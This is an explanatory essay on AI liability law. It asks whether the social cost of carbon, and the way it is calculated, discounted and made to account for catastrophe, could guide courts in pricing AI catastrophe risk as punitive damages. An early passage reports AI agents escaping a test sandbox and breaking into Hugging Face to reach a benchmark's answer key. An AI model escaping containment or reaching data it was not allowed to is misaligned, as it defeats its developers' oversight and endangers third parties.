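# The Social Cost of Carbon as a Precedent for Pricing AI Catastrophe in Damages Awards

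## Why a court might need a price for a catastrophe

Tort law lets people sue over civil wrongs other than a broken contract, such as a car crash, a botched operation or a defective product. Courts usually award money based on the harm the claimant has suffered. That measure works badly for an activity that mostly does little harm but occasionally threatens enormous harm. Many AI researchers, and some lawyers, think developing advanced AI is such an activity. A developer who releases a system that causes a modest injury may also have run a small risk of a disaster that kills a million people. A court award would cover only the injury, and if the disaster happened, nobody could collect an award to match it.

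In a minor incident in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the data they reached, the answers to a test of hacking skill, was fairly harmless, and that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize its own agents were responsible. Porcaro adds that it is easy to imagine the same thing happening to a more sensitive target. A suit over the breach would presumably recover the cost of investigating it and cleaning up, but it would recover nothing for the targets the agents might have hit but didn't.

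Such incidents have made liability a popular idea. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, though few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes rogue. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable care, as a tiger's owner does in many places. Strict liability makes it easier to show that a developer must pay, but the amount still depends on the harm actually done. Some lawsuits don't require a court to set an amount. When four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California in November 2026,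 Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asked for a court order governing the companies' conduct, which a judge can grant or refuse without pricing anything.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests the outcome could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil calls these cases near misses or warning shots, and accepts that the scheme works poorly if they turn out to be rare. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the goal as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. After the summer's incidents, Weil (2026) proposed three changes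 to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

To award damages for the risk of a catastrophe, a court needs a catastrophe figure, meaning a dollar estimate of the expected loss from a rare and very large disaster, offered for legal or official use. A jury that knows only that things might have gone worse has no basis for setting an amount.

The best-known official price for disputed future harm is the social cost of carbon, the present dollar value of all the future harm done by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest 2026) gives the Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate from 2023 as $190 a ton, or about $240 in 2026 dollars. The agency had used values between $1 and $8 in a 2019 rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social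 Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), and it withdrew the $190 estimate in March 2025.

### External cost, expected loss and tail risk

Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone outside the transaction that produces it. A commuter pays for gasoline, but other people breathe most of the exhaust. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Weil says that when a customer uses a product OpenAI sells, the price doesn't include the risk to everyone else. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A tax or a damages award can do that, but someone has to estimate the cost first.

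The natural measure of a cost that may never arise is expected loss, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1-in-10 chance of a $1 million loss and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. The smaller loss adds $100,000 to the expected loss and the larger adds $10 million, so about 99 percent of the $10.1 million total comes from an event that will almost certainly not happen. The part of expected loss that comes from unlikely but extreme outcomes is called tail risk, and it is the part that experience helps least to estimate. If the true chance of the larger loss were 1 in 100,000, the total would fall to $1.1 million, and a few uneventful years would hardly help anyone tell which of the two chances was right.

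It is unclear whether AI losses have this shape. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest single losses grow. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 suit against Google over AI search results that allegedly cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. It concludes that rare, severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss unless substantial effort goes into controlling them. Two lawsuits are weak evidence for that, and the conclusion depends mostly on experts' fears about bioterrorism and loss of control. The abstract of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* goes further and places most of the expected harm from AI in scenarios where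 compensation would not be feasible. Weil's proposal depends on this premise, so someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible will see no need for punitive damages to cover such harm.

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe still need a price for it to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and they cannot get that price by observing the AI system. Weil described to Filan a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, which he called a good bet for the company and a bad one for everyone else. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. Filan said US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the gain and supports Weil's judgment. At $5 million a life, the expected loss is $40 billion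 and the bet looks acceptable, unless the calculation also counts future generations, as Weil's does.

### Compensatory and punitive damages

Compensatory damages are money awarded to make up for a claimant's loss. In theory, they leave the claimant indifferent between being injured and paid, and never being injured. They also put a price on causing injury. A developer that expects to pay for the injuries its product causes has a reason to prevent them, as long as prevention costs less than the injuries would.

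The incentive stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company. A company with $50 billion in assets and insurance would lose everything it has in either a $100 billion disaster or a $1 trillion one. Past the point of bankruptcy, as Weil puts it in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get. That point depends partly on how much insurers will cover. Weil told Filan that current policies tend to top out around $10 billion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in full or nearly so. In this debate, an uninsurable risk is the risk of a harm so large that no one could pay or enforce an award for it afterwards. That could happen through bankruptcy or, in worse cases, because the catastrophe stopped the courts from working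 or human extinction left no claimant.

Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. One old argument for them is that compensation alone can charge a company too little. If a company injures ten people and only one sues successfully, fully compensating that person charges the company for a tenth of the harm it did, and a larger award can make up the difference. Weil's proposal extends this reasoning much further, to harms that never happened. He concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks, and that current law reserves them for malicious or reckless conduct. The claimants in the small case would also collect money for a disaster that never touched them. Weil can accept this because he is concerned with what the developer expects to pay, but a judge who sees damages as redress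 for the claimant may find it harder to accept.

### An agency's analysis and a court's finding

American agencies have long had to weigh the costs and benefits of what they propose. In a 1993 executive order quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, President Clinton told them to assess all the available alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating." A 2003 White House document, Circular A-4, set out a standard method. An agency calculates the climate benefit of a proposal by multiplying the tons of emissions avoided by the social cost of carbon, in dollars per ton. It can then weigh that figure alongside the other benefits and the costs.

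Prest illustrates this with a state agency choosing among three pieces of equipment that do the same job.

| Option | Ordinary cost | Carbon dioxide | Total at $190 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 2 tons | $780 |
| B | $500 | 1 ton | $690 |
| C | $800 | none | $800 |

Without a carbon price the agency buys A, and at $190 a ton it buys B. It would buy B at any price between $100 and $300, so two economists' estimates could differ by a factor of nearly three without changing the agency's choice.

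A damages award has no such slack. If a defendant had to pay for a million tons, the gap between those two prices would be worth almost $200 million, and the parties would have reason to fight over all of it. The procedure is also different, because a court makes findings of fact about the case before it, using evidence that each side presents and the other attacks. In an American tort trial, the judge usually resolves questions of law and the jury resolves questions of fact. Under Weil's proposal, as he explained it to Filan, a judge would decide whether punitive damages were available, and a jury would set the amount after hearing rival experts describe how bad things could have been.

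Weil has two answers to the worry that juries cannot do this. The first is that every policy for reducing AI risk rests at least implicitly on some estimate of the risk, and a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after a particular system has failed in a revealing way. Both points are fair, but Prest's equipment example suggests a limit to the first point. A regulator can make the right choice using a very rough implicit estimate, whereas a jury has to name a sum. Weil's second answer is that awards need only be right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect, so juries can err in both directions if the errors balance out. That may be enough for deterrence, but a defendant whose jury errs high still pays too much.

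### Three legal uses of a disputed figure

Legal institutions can use a contested number in three different ways, and people arguing about the social cost of carbon often switch between them.

The most familiar use of such a price is as an input to regulation. By Prest's count, federal agencies have used the social cost of carbon in analyzing more than 150 proposed and final rules. The figure is one of many in an analysis, and nobody has to pay it. A court that reviews the rule asks whether the agency acted reasonably and explained its reasoning, and an agency can meet that standard with a number that many economists would reject.

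A party may also have to prove a disputed figure at a hearing. Each side calls expert witnesses, cross-examines the other side's, and asks the decision-maker to find which value the evidence supports. Minnesota's utility regulators held such a hearing on the social cost of carbon.

Finally, a court can use a figure to calculate what a defendant owes. Claimants in Brazil have asked courts to multiply the tons a defendant was responsible for by a price per ton and order the defendant to pay the result. Weil's punitive damages would also use a catastrophe figure this way, which is harder because the catastrophe has not occurred.

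Some uses of the social cost of carbon fall between regulatory analysis and damages awards because they help set payments from one party to another. New York's utility regulators, for example, based a 2016 formula for payments to nuclear power plants partly on the federal carbon figure. Prest, who favors wider use of the figure, warns that it can become more controversial when it directly determines payments than when it only informs a decision.

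Agencies' long reliance on the social cost of carbon is weak evidence that it would survive as a measure of damages, since no agency had to defend the exact figure against a party who would pay it. The federal government's later rejection of the figure is also weak evidence that it would fail in court. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. That instruction changed what federal officials may count without settling what a ton of carbon dioxide costs, and states still use the withdrawn estimate.

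The social cost of carbon is a precedent in the loose sense that institutions have experience with it. Federal agencies have been calculating, revising and defending a number of this kind since 2008, and their opponents have been attacking it. It is not a precedent in the legal sense of a decision that later courts must follow, and no American court has to use it when setting damages for carbon or anything else.

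Weil mentions carbon mainly as a contrast to AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide emitted at a given moment does the same damage, so a government can measure emissions and tax them, but hardly anyone can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil expects that people injured by AI can often identify the system responsible. However, two systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and there is no unit of risk for a government to measure and tax. He therefore prefers a tax for carbon and lawsuits for AI. Carbon is also easier to price, because one figure per ton can be used in thousands of separate decisions, while pricing an AI catastrophe would require a new estimate for each system that failed.

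## How the social cost of carbon is calculated

Nobody can observe the harm that one ton of carbon dioxide does, so economists estimate it with an integrated assessment model, a computer model of the world's economy and climate that links emissions, warming and economic loss. They run the model twice, the second time with an extra ton in the air, and put a price on the difference.

### From one ton to a dollar figure

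Both runs use the same baseline, which is a projection of population, income and carbon dioxide emissions. It usually covers two or three centuries, because carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet then. The choice of baseline affects the answer because a larger and richer population has more to lose, and an extra ton usually does more harm in a world that is already hot.

For the second run, the modeler adds the extra ton in a chosen year. Because one ton barely changes the temperature, modelers usually add a much larger pulse and divide the resulting harm by the number of tons. The resulting warming depends on climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave a best estimate of about 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. By 2021 it had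 kept the best estimate and narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, as Cai notes in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025).

A damage function then estimates the monetary loss from warming. The simplest ones set the loss as a share of world output that grows with the square of the warming, so the share lost at 4°C is four times the share lost at 2°C. More detailed ones add up separate losses from causes such as failed crops, deaths and flooding. The modeler calculates the losses for every year of both runs and subtracts one run's losses from the other's, which gives a long series of small yearly differences.

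The last step is to convert each future difference to its value today and add them up. Economists do this with a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce a future loss for each year until it occurs. Suppose an extra ton caused $2 of harm every year for 200 years, or $400 in all. That harm would be worth about $98 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $66 at 3 percent and $29 at 7 percent. Real estimates tend to be more sensitive to the rate, because the yearly harm grows as the world gets warmer and richer, which puts more of the total in the distant future.

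### The federal method of 2010

Federal agencies at first priced carbon dioxide inconsistently. In one fuel-economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide, while the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20 in a 2008 regulation. After stopgap values in 2009, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) provided the first thorough common estimates. The group, which brought together a dozen agencies and White House offices, used three models that economists already relied on and gave them equal weight.

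William Nordhaus's model, DICE, treats the world as a single economy. Climate losses in one year also leave less to invest for later years, which by itself raises the model's social cost of carbon by about 25 percent. Chris Hope's PAGE has eight regions and treats most of its settings as uncertain, including how steeply losses rise with temperature. By default, it assumes that rich countries can eventually avoid up to 90 percent of the economic harm from warming beyond 2°C by adapting. Richard Tol's FUND has sixteen regions and calculates losses separately for eight sectors, such as farming, energy and health. Extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow and milder winters save lives, so FUND can show a net gain from a little warming.

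The models' damage estimates differed widely even for modest warming, where experience should help most. FUND's estimates fell well below the 5th percentile of PAGE's range, while DICE's were at roughly the 95th. The group acknowledged the problem but kept the damage functions unchanged because it saw no better way to convert warming into monetary damages without starting its own research program.

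The group standardized three inputs. All three models used the same probability distribution for climate sensitivity, with a median of 3°C and a 5 percent chance of more than about 7°C. The group took five scenarios for population, income and emissions from a Stanford modeling exercise. Four assumed business as usual, and one assumed that emissions would fall far enough to stabilize greenhouse gases. The group also used constant discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent.

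Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates make 45 combinations. The group ran the models many times with random draws of climate sensitivity and, in PAGE and FUND, of other uncertain settings. It averaged the results at each discount rate across models and scenarios, weighting the scenarios equally because it found too little evidence of how likely each one was. For a ton emitted in 2010, the averages were $5 at 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent, in 2007 dollars. The group treated $21 as the central value and added a fourth value, the 95th percentile at 3 percent, to represent worse-than-expected outcomes.

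The group designed these prices for rules that change the world's total emissions only slightly, and it left open whether they suit a policy big enough to change the baseline.

### The EPA's method of 2023

The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the three ready-made models with four separate modules for the baseline, climate, damages and discounting. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had recommended this in 2017, partly so that specialists could revise one module without rebuilding the rest.

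The EPA replaced five fixed scenarios with thousands of possible paths for population, income and emissions up to 2300, developed by the research institute Resources for the Future. It used a simple climate model called FaIR to estimate the warming from those emissions, and three damage modules to estimate the resulting losses. The first module covers areas smaller than a country. The second, from a team led by Kevin Rennert, works country by country. That team's own 2022 estimate of the social cost of carbon was $185 a ton. The third is a single function that Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner fitted to earlier studies of total climate losses.

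The EPA combined each of the three damage modules with three discount rates, which start near 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent and then vary with economic growth, to produce nine sets of random draws. Averaging across the damage modules gave $340, $190 and $120, respectively, for a ton emitted in 2020. The EPA thought these figures were probably too low, because the modules left out, and so counted as zero, most of the harm from changing rainfall and extreme weather and all the harm from ocean acidification.

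Each estimate applies to a ton emitted in a particular year and is stated in a particular year's dollars. A later ton costs more because it adds warming to a hotter and richer world. After adjusting for inflation, the EPA's central value rises from $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 to $310 for one emitted in 2050. The table compares the federal values for a ton emitted in the same year, with the discount rate in brackets.

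| Estimates | Emission year | Dollar year | Highest rate | Central rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2020 | 2007 | $7 (5%) | $26 (3%) | $42 (2.5%) |
| 2016 | 2020 | 2007 | $12 (5%) | $42 (3%) | $62 (2.5%) |
| 2021 interim | 2020 | 2020 | $14 (5%) | $51 (3%) | $76 (2.5%) |
| 2023, EPA | 2020 | 2020 | $120 (2.5%) | $190 (2%) | $340 (1.5%) |

The second row comes from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2016), the group's last update before 2021. The central value had risen from $26 to $42 mainly because the group adopted newer versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND in 2013, while keeping its scenarios and discount rates. The 2021 values are the 2016 values adjusted for inflation, so the increase from $42 to $51 reflects no new research.

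A legal briefing on JD Supra attributed the jump from $51 to $190 largely to a lower discount rate and better science, and the table allows a rough split between the two. In the 2021 estimates, lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent raises the figure from $51 to $76. The EPA's new method gives $120 at a starting rate of 2.5 percent and $190 at 2 percent. Together, the two rate cuts multiply the figure by about 2.4, and everything else multiplies it by about 1.6. Some of that 1.6 also comes from discounting, because the EPA's rates tend to decline over time, while the older ones stayed constant.

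### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52,000 at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent. The loss therefore has less than a hundredth of the weight at 7 percent that it has at 2 percent.

Economists usually explain the rate with a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

discount rate = time preference + (elasticity × growth)

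Time preference is the yearly rate at which people care less about well-being simply because it comes later. Growth is the yearly increase in consumption per person. The elasticity measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. At an elasticity of 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and at an elasticity of 2 it matters a quarter as much. If people in 2120 are richer than people today, losing a dollar will matter less to them, so the rule discounts their losses even when time preference is zero.

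For its central estimate, the EPA used a time preference of 0.2 percent and an elasticity of 1.24. In a simulated future where consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 0.2 + (1.24 × 2), or 2.68 percent. It falls to 1.44 percent if consumption grows by 1 percent, and to 0.2 percent if there is no growth. A future loss therefore counts for much more if consumption has stagnated than if it has grown quickly, whereas the constant rates used in 2010 gave the loss the same weight in both cases.

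One way to choose the discount rate is to infer it from how people save and invest their own money. The Interagency Working Group relied mainly on this approach in 2010. Its supporters argue that a dollar invested today at the market rate could grow into enough to compensate future victims, so spending it to prevent a loss smaller than that future amount would be wasteful. The group recognized that nobody has to set the money aside, which weakens the argument.

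Market returns also support several discount rates. The group calculated that safe government bonds had returned about 2.7 percent a year after tax and inflation, which supported its central rate of 3 percent. Riskier investments had returned about 5 percent, a rate that makes sense if climate losses are largest when the economy is doing well, because preventing them would then mostly help people who are already rich. The White House's Circular A-4 also recommended 7 percent, the return on private capital, for rules that displace private investment. The group did not use 7 percent because its models measure harm as lost consumption. In 2015, the White House budget office also said the rate was not appropriate for comparing costs and benefits across generations.

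By 2023 interest rates had been falling for decades. The EPA found that ten-year Treasury bonds had returned an average of 1.6 to 2.0 percent after inflation from 1991 to 2020, depending on the inflation measure, and 2.1 to 2.8 percent from 1973 to 2020. It chose starting discount rates to cover both periods. Few investments last as long as the effects of climate change, but the agency also cited work by Stefano Giglio and colleagues on very long housing contracts in Britain and Singapore. Buyers there discounted housing a century away at about 2.6 percent a year. Because property is risky, the rate for a safe investment should be lower.

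Other economists start from what present people owe to future ones. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give people's well-being less weight because they live later. On this view, time preference should be zero, or slightly above zero to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the loss. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1 percent a year, which implies a roughly 90 percent chance that humanity survives the next century. With an elasticity of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, Stern's discount rate was 1.4 percent.

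The usual objection to Stern's low discount rate is that nobody behaves as it implies. The Interagency Working Group pointed out that, in one standard model of saving, people with Stern's preferences would save 93 percent of their income. Stern answered that allowing for technical progress lowers the percentage. The group concluded that ethical arguments could justify discount rates from about 1.4 to 3.1 percent, but it found the low end hard to defend. Specialists still disagree widely. Cai reports that a survey of them by Moritz Drupp and colleagues found a median answer of 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

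When people disagree about the discount rate, averaging their valuations gives a higher figure than averaging their rates. Suppose two jurors have to value a $1 million loss a century away, and one favors a rate of 1 percent and the other 5 percent. If they compromise on 3 percent, they get $52,000. If they instead average their separate valuations of $370,000 and $7,600, they get about $189,000, which is equivalent to using a single rate of about 1.7 percent. The further away the loss is, the closer this equivalent rate gets to the lower of the two. Economists apply the same reasoning to uncertainty about future interest rates, which is why the 2010 estimates included a 2.5 percent rate and why the EPA's rates tend to decline.

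### Global or domestic harm

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so most of the harm from a ton emitted in Ohio falls on people outside the United States. A domestic-only figure leaves that harm out.

The case for a domestic-only figure starts with the fact that Americans bear most of the cost of American rules. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 also told agencies to focus on benefits to citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. Supporters of a global figure often answer that if the United States counts the harm it does to other countries, those countries will cut their own emissions in return. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who prefer a domestic figure doubt that other countries will fully reciprocate.

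In 2010 the Interagency Working Group chose a global figure because American emissions do harm everywhere and no country can stop climate change alone. The EPA later added that harm abroad also hurts Americans. About 9 million US citizens lived abroad in 2020, and American companies had $6.15 trillion of direct investment there. Floods in Thailand in 2011 cost the American disk-drive maker Western Digital $199 million and forced at least two carmakers to halt or sharply reduce production in the United States. The EPA also noted that agencies already count the full cost of a rule to firms operating in the United States, even when foreign owners bear part of it.

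These examples are good evidence that a figure based only on physical damage inside US borders is too low, but they don't show that Americans suffer anything close to the global total. Justifying the global figure requires either the reciprocity argument or the view that harm to foreigners matters in its own right.

Counting only the harm to the United States makes the figure much smaller. The 2010 group put the American share of the harm at 7 to 10 percent using FUND, or about 23 percent if every country loses the same fraction of its income, and it called these numbers "highly speculative." The EPA's $190 would fall to $13 with a 7 percent share and $44 with a 23 percent share. Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, rebuilt FUND to cover 198 countries separately. In their main case, the United States loses $1.20 from each ton out of a world total of $8.40, or about 14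 percent. China loses $3.90, while India gains slightly because the benefit to its crops outweighs its losses.

Low domestic figures often reflect the choice of discount rate as well as geography. In its 2019 power plant rule, the EPA got a range of $1 to $8 by counting only domestic harm and using discount rates of 7 and 3 percent.

Calculating a global figure also requires deciding whether a dollar of damage should count equally everywhere. A $500 loss hurts someone more in a country where the average income is $2,000 than in one where it is $40,000, so some economists give losses in poor countries extra weight. The 2010 group decided against such weights for domestic regulation, and its method counts a dollar of loss the same in every country.

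### Recent estimates and their spread

New research can greatly change parts of the estimate. In September 2026, Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study in *Nature Climate Change* on how heat affects work. They estimated that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 cost $41 in lost productivity, as Kerlin (2026) reports in *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity*. The team combined climate projections with data on how much heat different jobs involve, then traced the effects with a model of the whole economy.

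*Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $1 to $108. Moore's team also used newer evidence to cut its estimate of the harm to agriculture from $95 to $29, a reduction larger than the entire central federal figure of 2021. The total social cost of carbon in the team's model therefore fell from $204 to $179, even though it now included a new kind of harm. Both totals are in 2020 dollars and use a starting discount rate of 2 percent.

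Other recent work suggests a higher cost. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, found that accounting for how warming differs between seasons adds about 16 percent to the projected damage to economic growth at midcentury. *Have Economists Been Underestimating the Cost of Climate Change*, an article on the website Earth.org, describes research that puts the loss at up to 30 percent of world output for each degree of warming, compared with 1 to 3 percent in most models that governments use. If that research is even roughly right, the EPA's $190 is much too low.

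*Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) collects 14,152 estimates from 446 papers. It reports them per ton of carbon, so the figures here are divided by 3.67 to give values per ton of carbon dioxide. After weighting the papers by quality, Tol found that the most common estimates for emissions in 2025 were between about $20 and $27 a ton, in 2024 dollars, but a long tail of high estimates raised the average to about $109. About 1 percent of the estimates showed a net benefit from emissions. The EPA's $190 is well above the average, although it applies to an earlier year and is in earlier dollars, which were worth more.

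Tol also found that raising time preference by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by about $18 a ton and the 95th percentile by about $90. Tol then recalculated the distribution using time preferences, elasticities and damage estimates from surveys and other research. The median rose by about $8, which suggests that published estimates are somewhat too low. The 95th percentile rose by $38, but the margin of error is so wide that the true change could be zero. Counting papers is a limited method because many share the same few models and assumptions, and a popular assumption can still be wrong.

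*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) shows the jurors' problem on a larger scale. It uses survey data on the patience and risk-taking of 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate a separate social cost of carbon for each person. The average of these figures was nearly six times the single figure calculated from everyone's average preferences. The paper calls this difference the Weitzman premium, after the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed how a few patient people come to dominate the valuation of distant losses. In one of the paper's alternative calculations, the ratio was nearly 200.

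Their estimate is low, at about $8 a ton of carbon dioxide on average and $2 for the median person, partly because they assume that people become less vulnerable to climate change as they get richer, and partly because ordinary people are less patient than economists in rich countries. The survey asked about private choices over a short period, so they used a separate survey of about 200 economists to translate the answers into preferences about public policy. The size of the premium depends on that translation. But wherever people disagree about discounting, the order in which an institution combines their opinions can matter more than most of the science.

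Hwang and Tol found a similar range by changing the damage function. They held time preference and elasticity fixed, treated the world's losses as a single sector, and got global totals from $1.10 to $189.20 a ton using different published functions. Tol built FUND and worked on all three of these 2025 papers, so the papers are not independent of one another.

### What is measured, what is modeled and what is a value judgment

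Some inputs come fairly directly from measurement, such as records of past emissions, temperatures and bond yields, and the observed effects of past heat waves on harvests and death rates. Someone still has to choose which data to use. The EPA's two periods for Treasury bonds gave noticeably different interest rates, and anyone who thinks the low rates since the 1990s were temporary has a reason to prefer the longer period.

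Most of the calculation depends on models of things nobody has yet observed. Cai distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: about a fixed number such as climate sensitivity, about future population and income, and about whether a model has the right structure. Some structural choices look trivial but have large effects. Early versions of DICE used ten-year time steps, and Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek found that this alone could raise the recommended carbon tax by as much as half compared with one-year steps. Doris Folini and colleagues later tested the climate part of the 2016 version against detailed climate models and found that Nordhaus had calibrated it badly. Experts can find and correct errors like these, so a hearing with competent witnesses on both sides could help.

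The remaining inputs are value judgments. They include whether harm to foreigners counts, whether a poor person's dollar should count for more, and how much future people matter compared with present ones. The elasticity is partly a fact about how people respond to risk and partly a view about inequality. Taking the discount rate from the bond market is also a value judgment, because it requires deciding that bond buyers' preferences should govern what happens to people who aren't born yet. The EPA acknowledged this while using market rates. An expert witness can tell a court what bonds have yielded and how many economists favor 2 percent, but no evidence can prove that a loss in 2150 should count for less because it happens in 2150. In the EPA's estimates, lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent raises the social cost of carbon by $150 a ton.

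## How catastrophic outcomes enter the estimate

An extra ton of carbon dioxide contributes to a catastrophe only by making one slightly more likely. Suppose that emitting another trillion tons would raise the chance of some disaster by 10 percentage points, and that the disaster would cost $100 trillion in today's money. The expected loss is $10 trillion, or $10 for each ton, which can simply be added to the ordinary damage from heat and floods. The 10 percentage points and the $100 trillion are hard to estimate because nothing like the disaster has happened before.

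The federal figure of 2010 included an allowance of this sort, but it sat inside the models, and each model handled it differently.

### Catastrophe in DICE, PAGE and FUND

Nordhaus based DICE's allowance for catastrophe on a survey of experts he published in 1994. He multiplied the chance of a catastrophe by its cost and added the product to the damage function, so DICE includes a modest expected cost in every run without ever simulating a catastrophe. According to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, DICE assumed a 4 percent chance of catastrophe at 2.5°C of warming.

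Some runs of Hope's PAGE include a catastrophe. Once warming passes a threshold, a sudden loss becomes possible, and its probability rises with further warming. The threshold, the rate of that rise and the size of the loss vary randomly from run to run. Tol's FUND has no catastrophe term, and Tol listed extreme climate scenarios among the "big unknowns" missing from it. Ordinary losses in FUND can still be large in runs with a high randomly drawn climate sensitivity.

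The table shows what each model contributed for a ton emitted in 2010, at a 3 percent discount rate and in 2007 dollars.

| Model | Treatment of catastrophe | Chance at 2.5°C | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Expected cost added to every run | 4 percent | $28 | $58 |
| PAGE | Sudden loss in some runs | Near zero | $30 | $113 |
| FUND | None | None | $6 | About $35 |

DICE and PAGE have almost the same average estimate, but PAGE's bad outcomes are about twice as costly, partly because the two models treat catastrophe differently. A model can count a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent of output as a 3 percent loss in every run, or as a 30 percent loss in a tenth of the runs. DICE uses the first method and PAGE uses the second. Both give the same average loss, but only the second produces disastrous runs. PAGE's other randomly varied inputs also widened the spread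 of its estimates.

The group did not report how much of its central $21 was a price for catastrophe, but an older version of DICE allows a rough estimate. In *Warming the World* (2000), Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the loss from 2.5°C of warming at 1.5 percent of world output, including about 1 percentage point for catastrophe. If the proportion was similar in the group's version, catastrophe accounted for about $19 of DICE's $28. DICE had a one-third weight in the average, so catastrophe in DICE alone would have contributed about $6 of the $21. PAGE's sudden losses would add an unknown amount. The gap between FUND and the other two models is a poor measure of catastrophe's share, because FUND also includes benefits from warming and a decline in people's vulnerability as they get richer.

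The group had some evidence that DICE and PAGE made catastrophe too unlikely. Elmar Kriegler and colleagues had studied climate tipping points using expert elicitation, a structured survey of specialists about probabilities or magnitudes that can't be measured directly. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. The experts' answers implied at least a 16 to 36 percent chance of crossing one or more of the main tipping points if the world warms by about 2 to 4°C. The group cautioned that crossing one need not cause an economic catastrophe. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, would take at least 300 years to collapse. The experts also disagreed widely, giving probabilities from 14 to 84 percent for dieback of the Amazon rainforest with a further 1.5 to 3°C of warming by 2100.

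### The 95th-percentile value

The group's fourth value, the 95th percentile at a 3 percent discount rate, was $65 for a ton emitted in 2010 and $81 for one emitted in 2020. The group added it largely because people may pay more to avoid a rare disaster than its expected cost. Someone might pay $150 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000, although the expected loss is $100. Under White House guidance, agencies were to ignore this preference in most cases, and the averages did not include it. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) kept the fourth value when it updated the estimates with newer versions of the models.

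The 95th percentile is a poor substitute for a price that reflects people's dislike of risk, because it marks the level that 5 percent of runs exceed without showing how far they exceed it. If a catastrophe occurs in 4 percent of runs, its cost could double or grow a hundredfold without moving the 95th percentile. Pooling the models also lowered the fourth value to $65, far below the $113 from PAGE alone, because two-thirds of the pooled runs came from models that never produce a sudden catastrophe.

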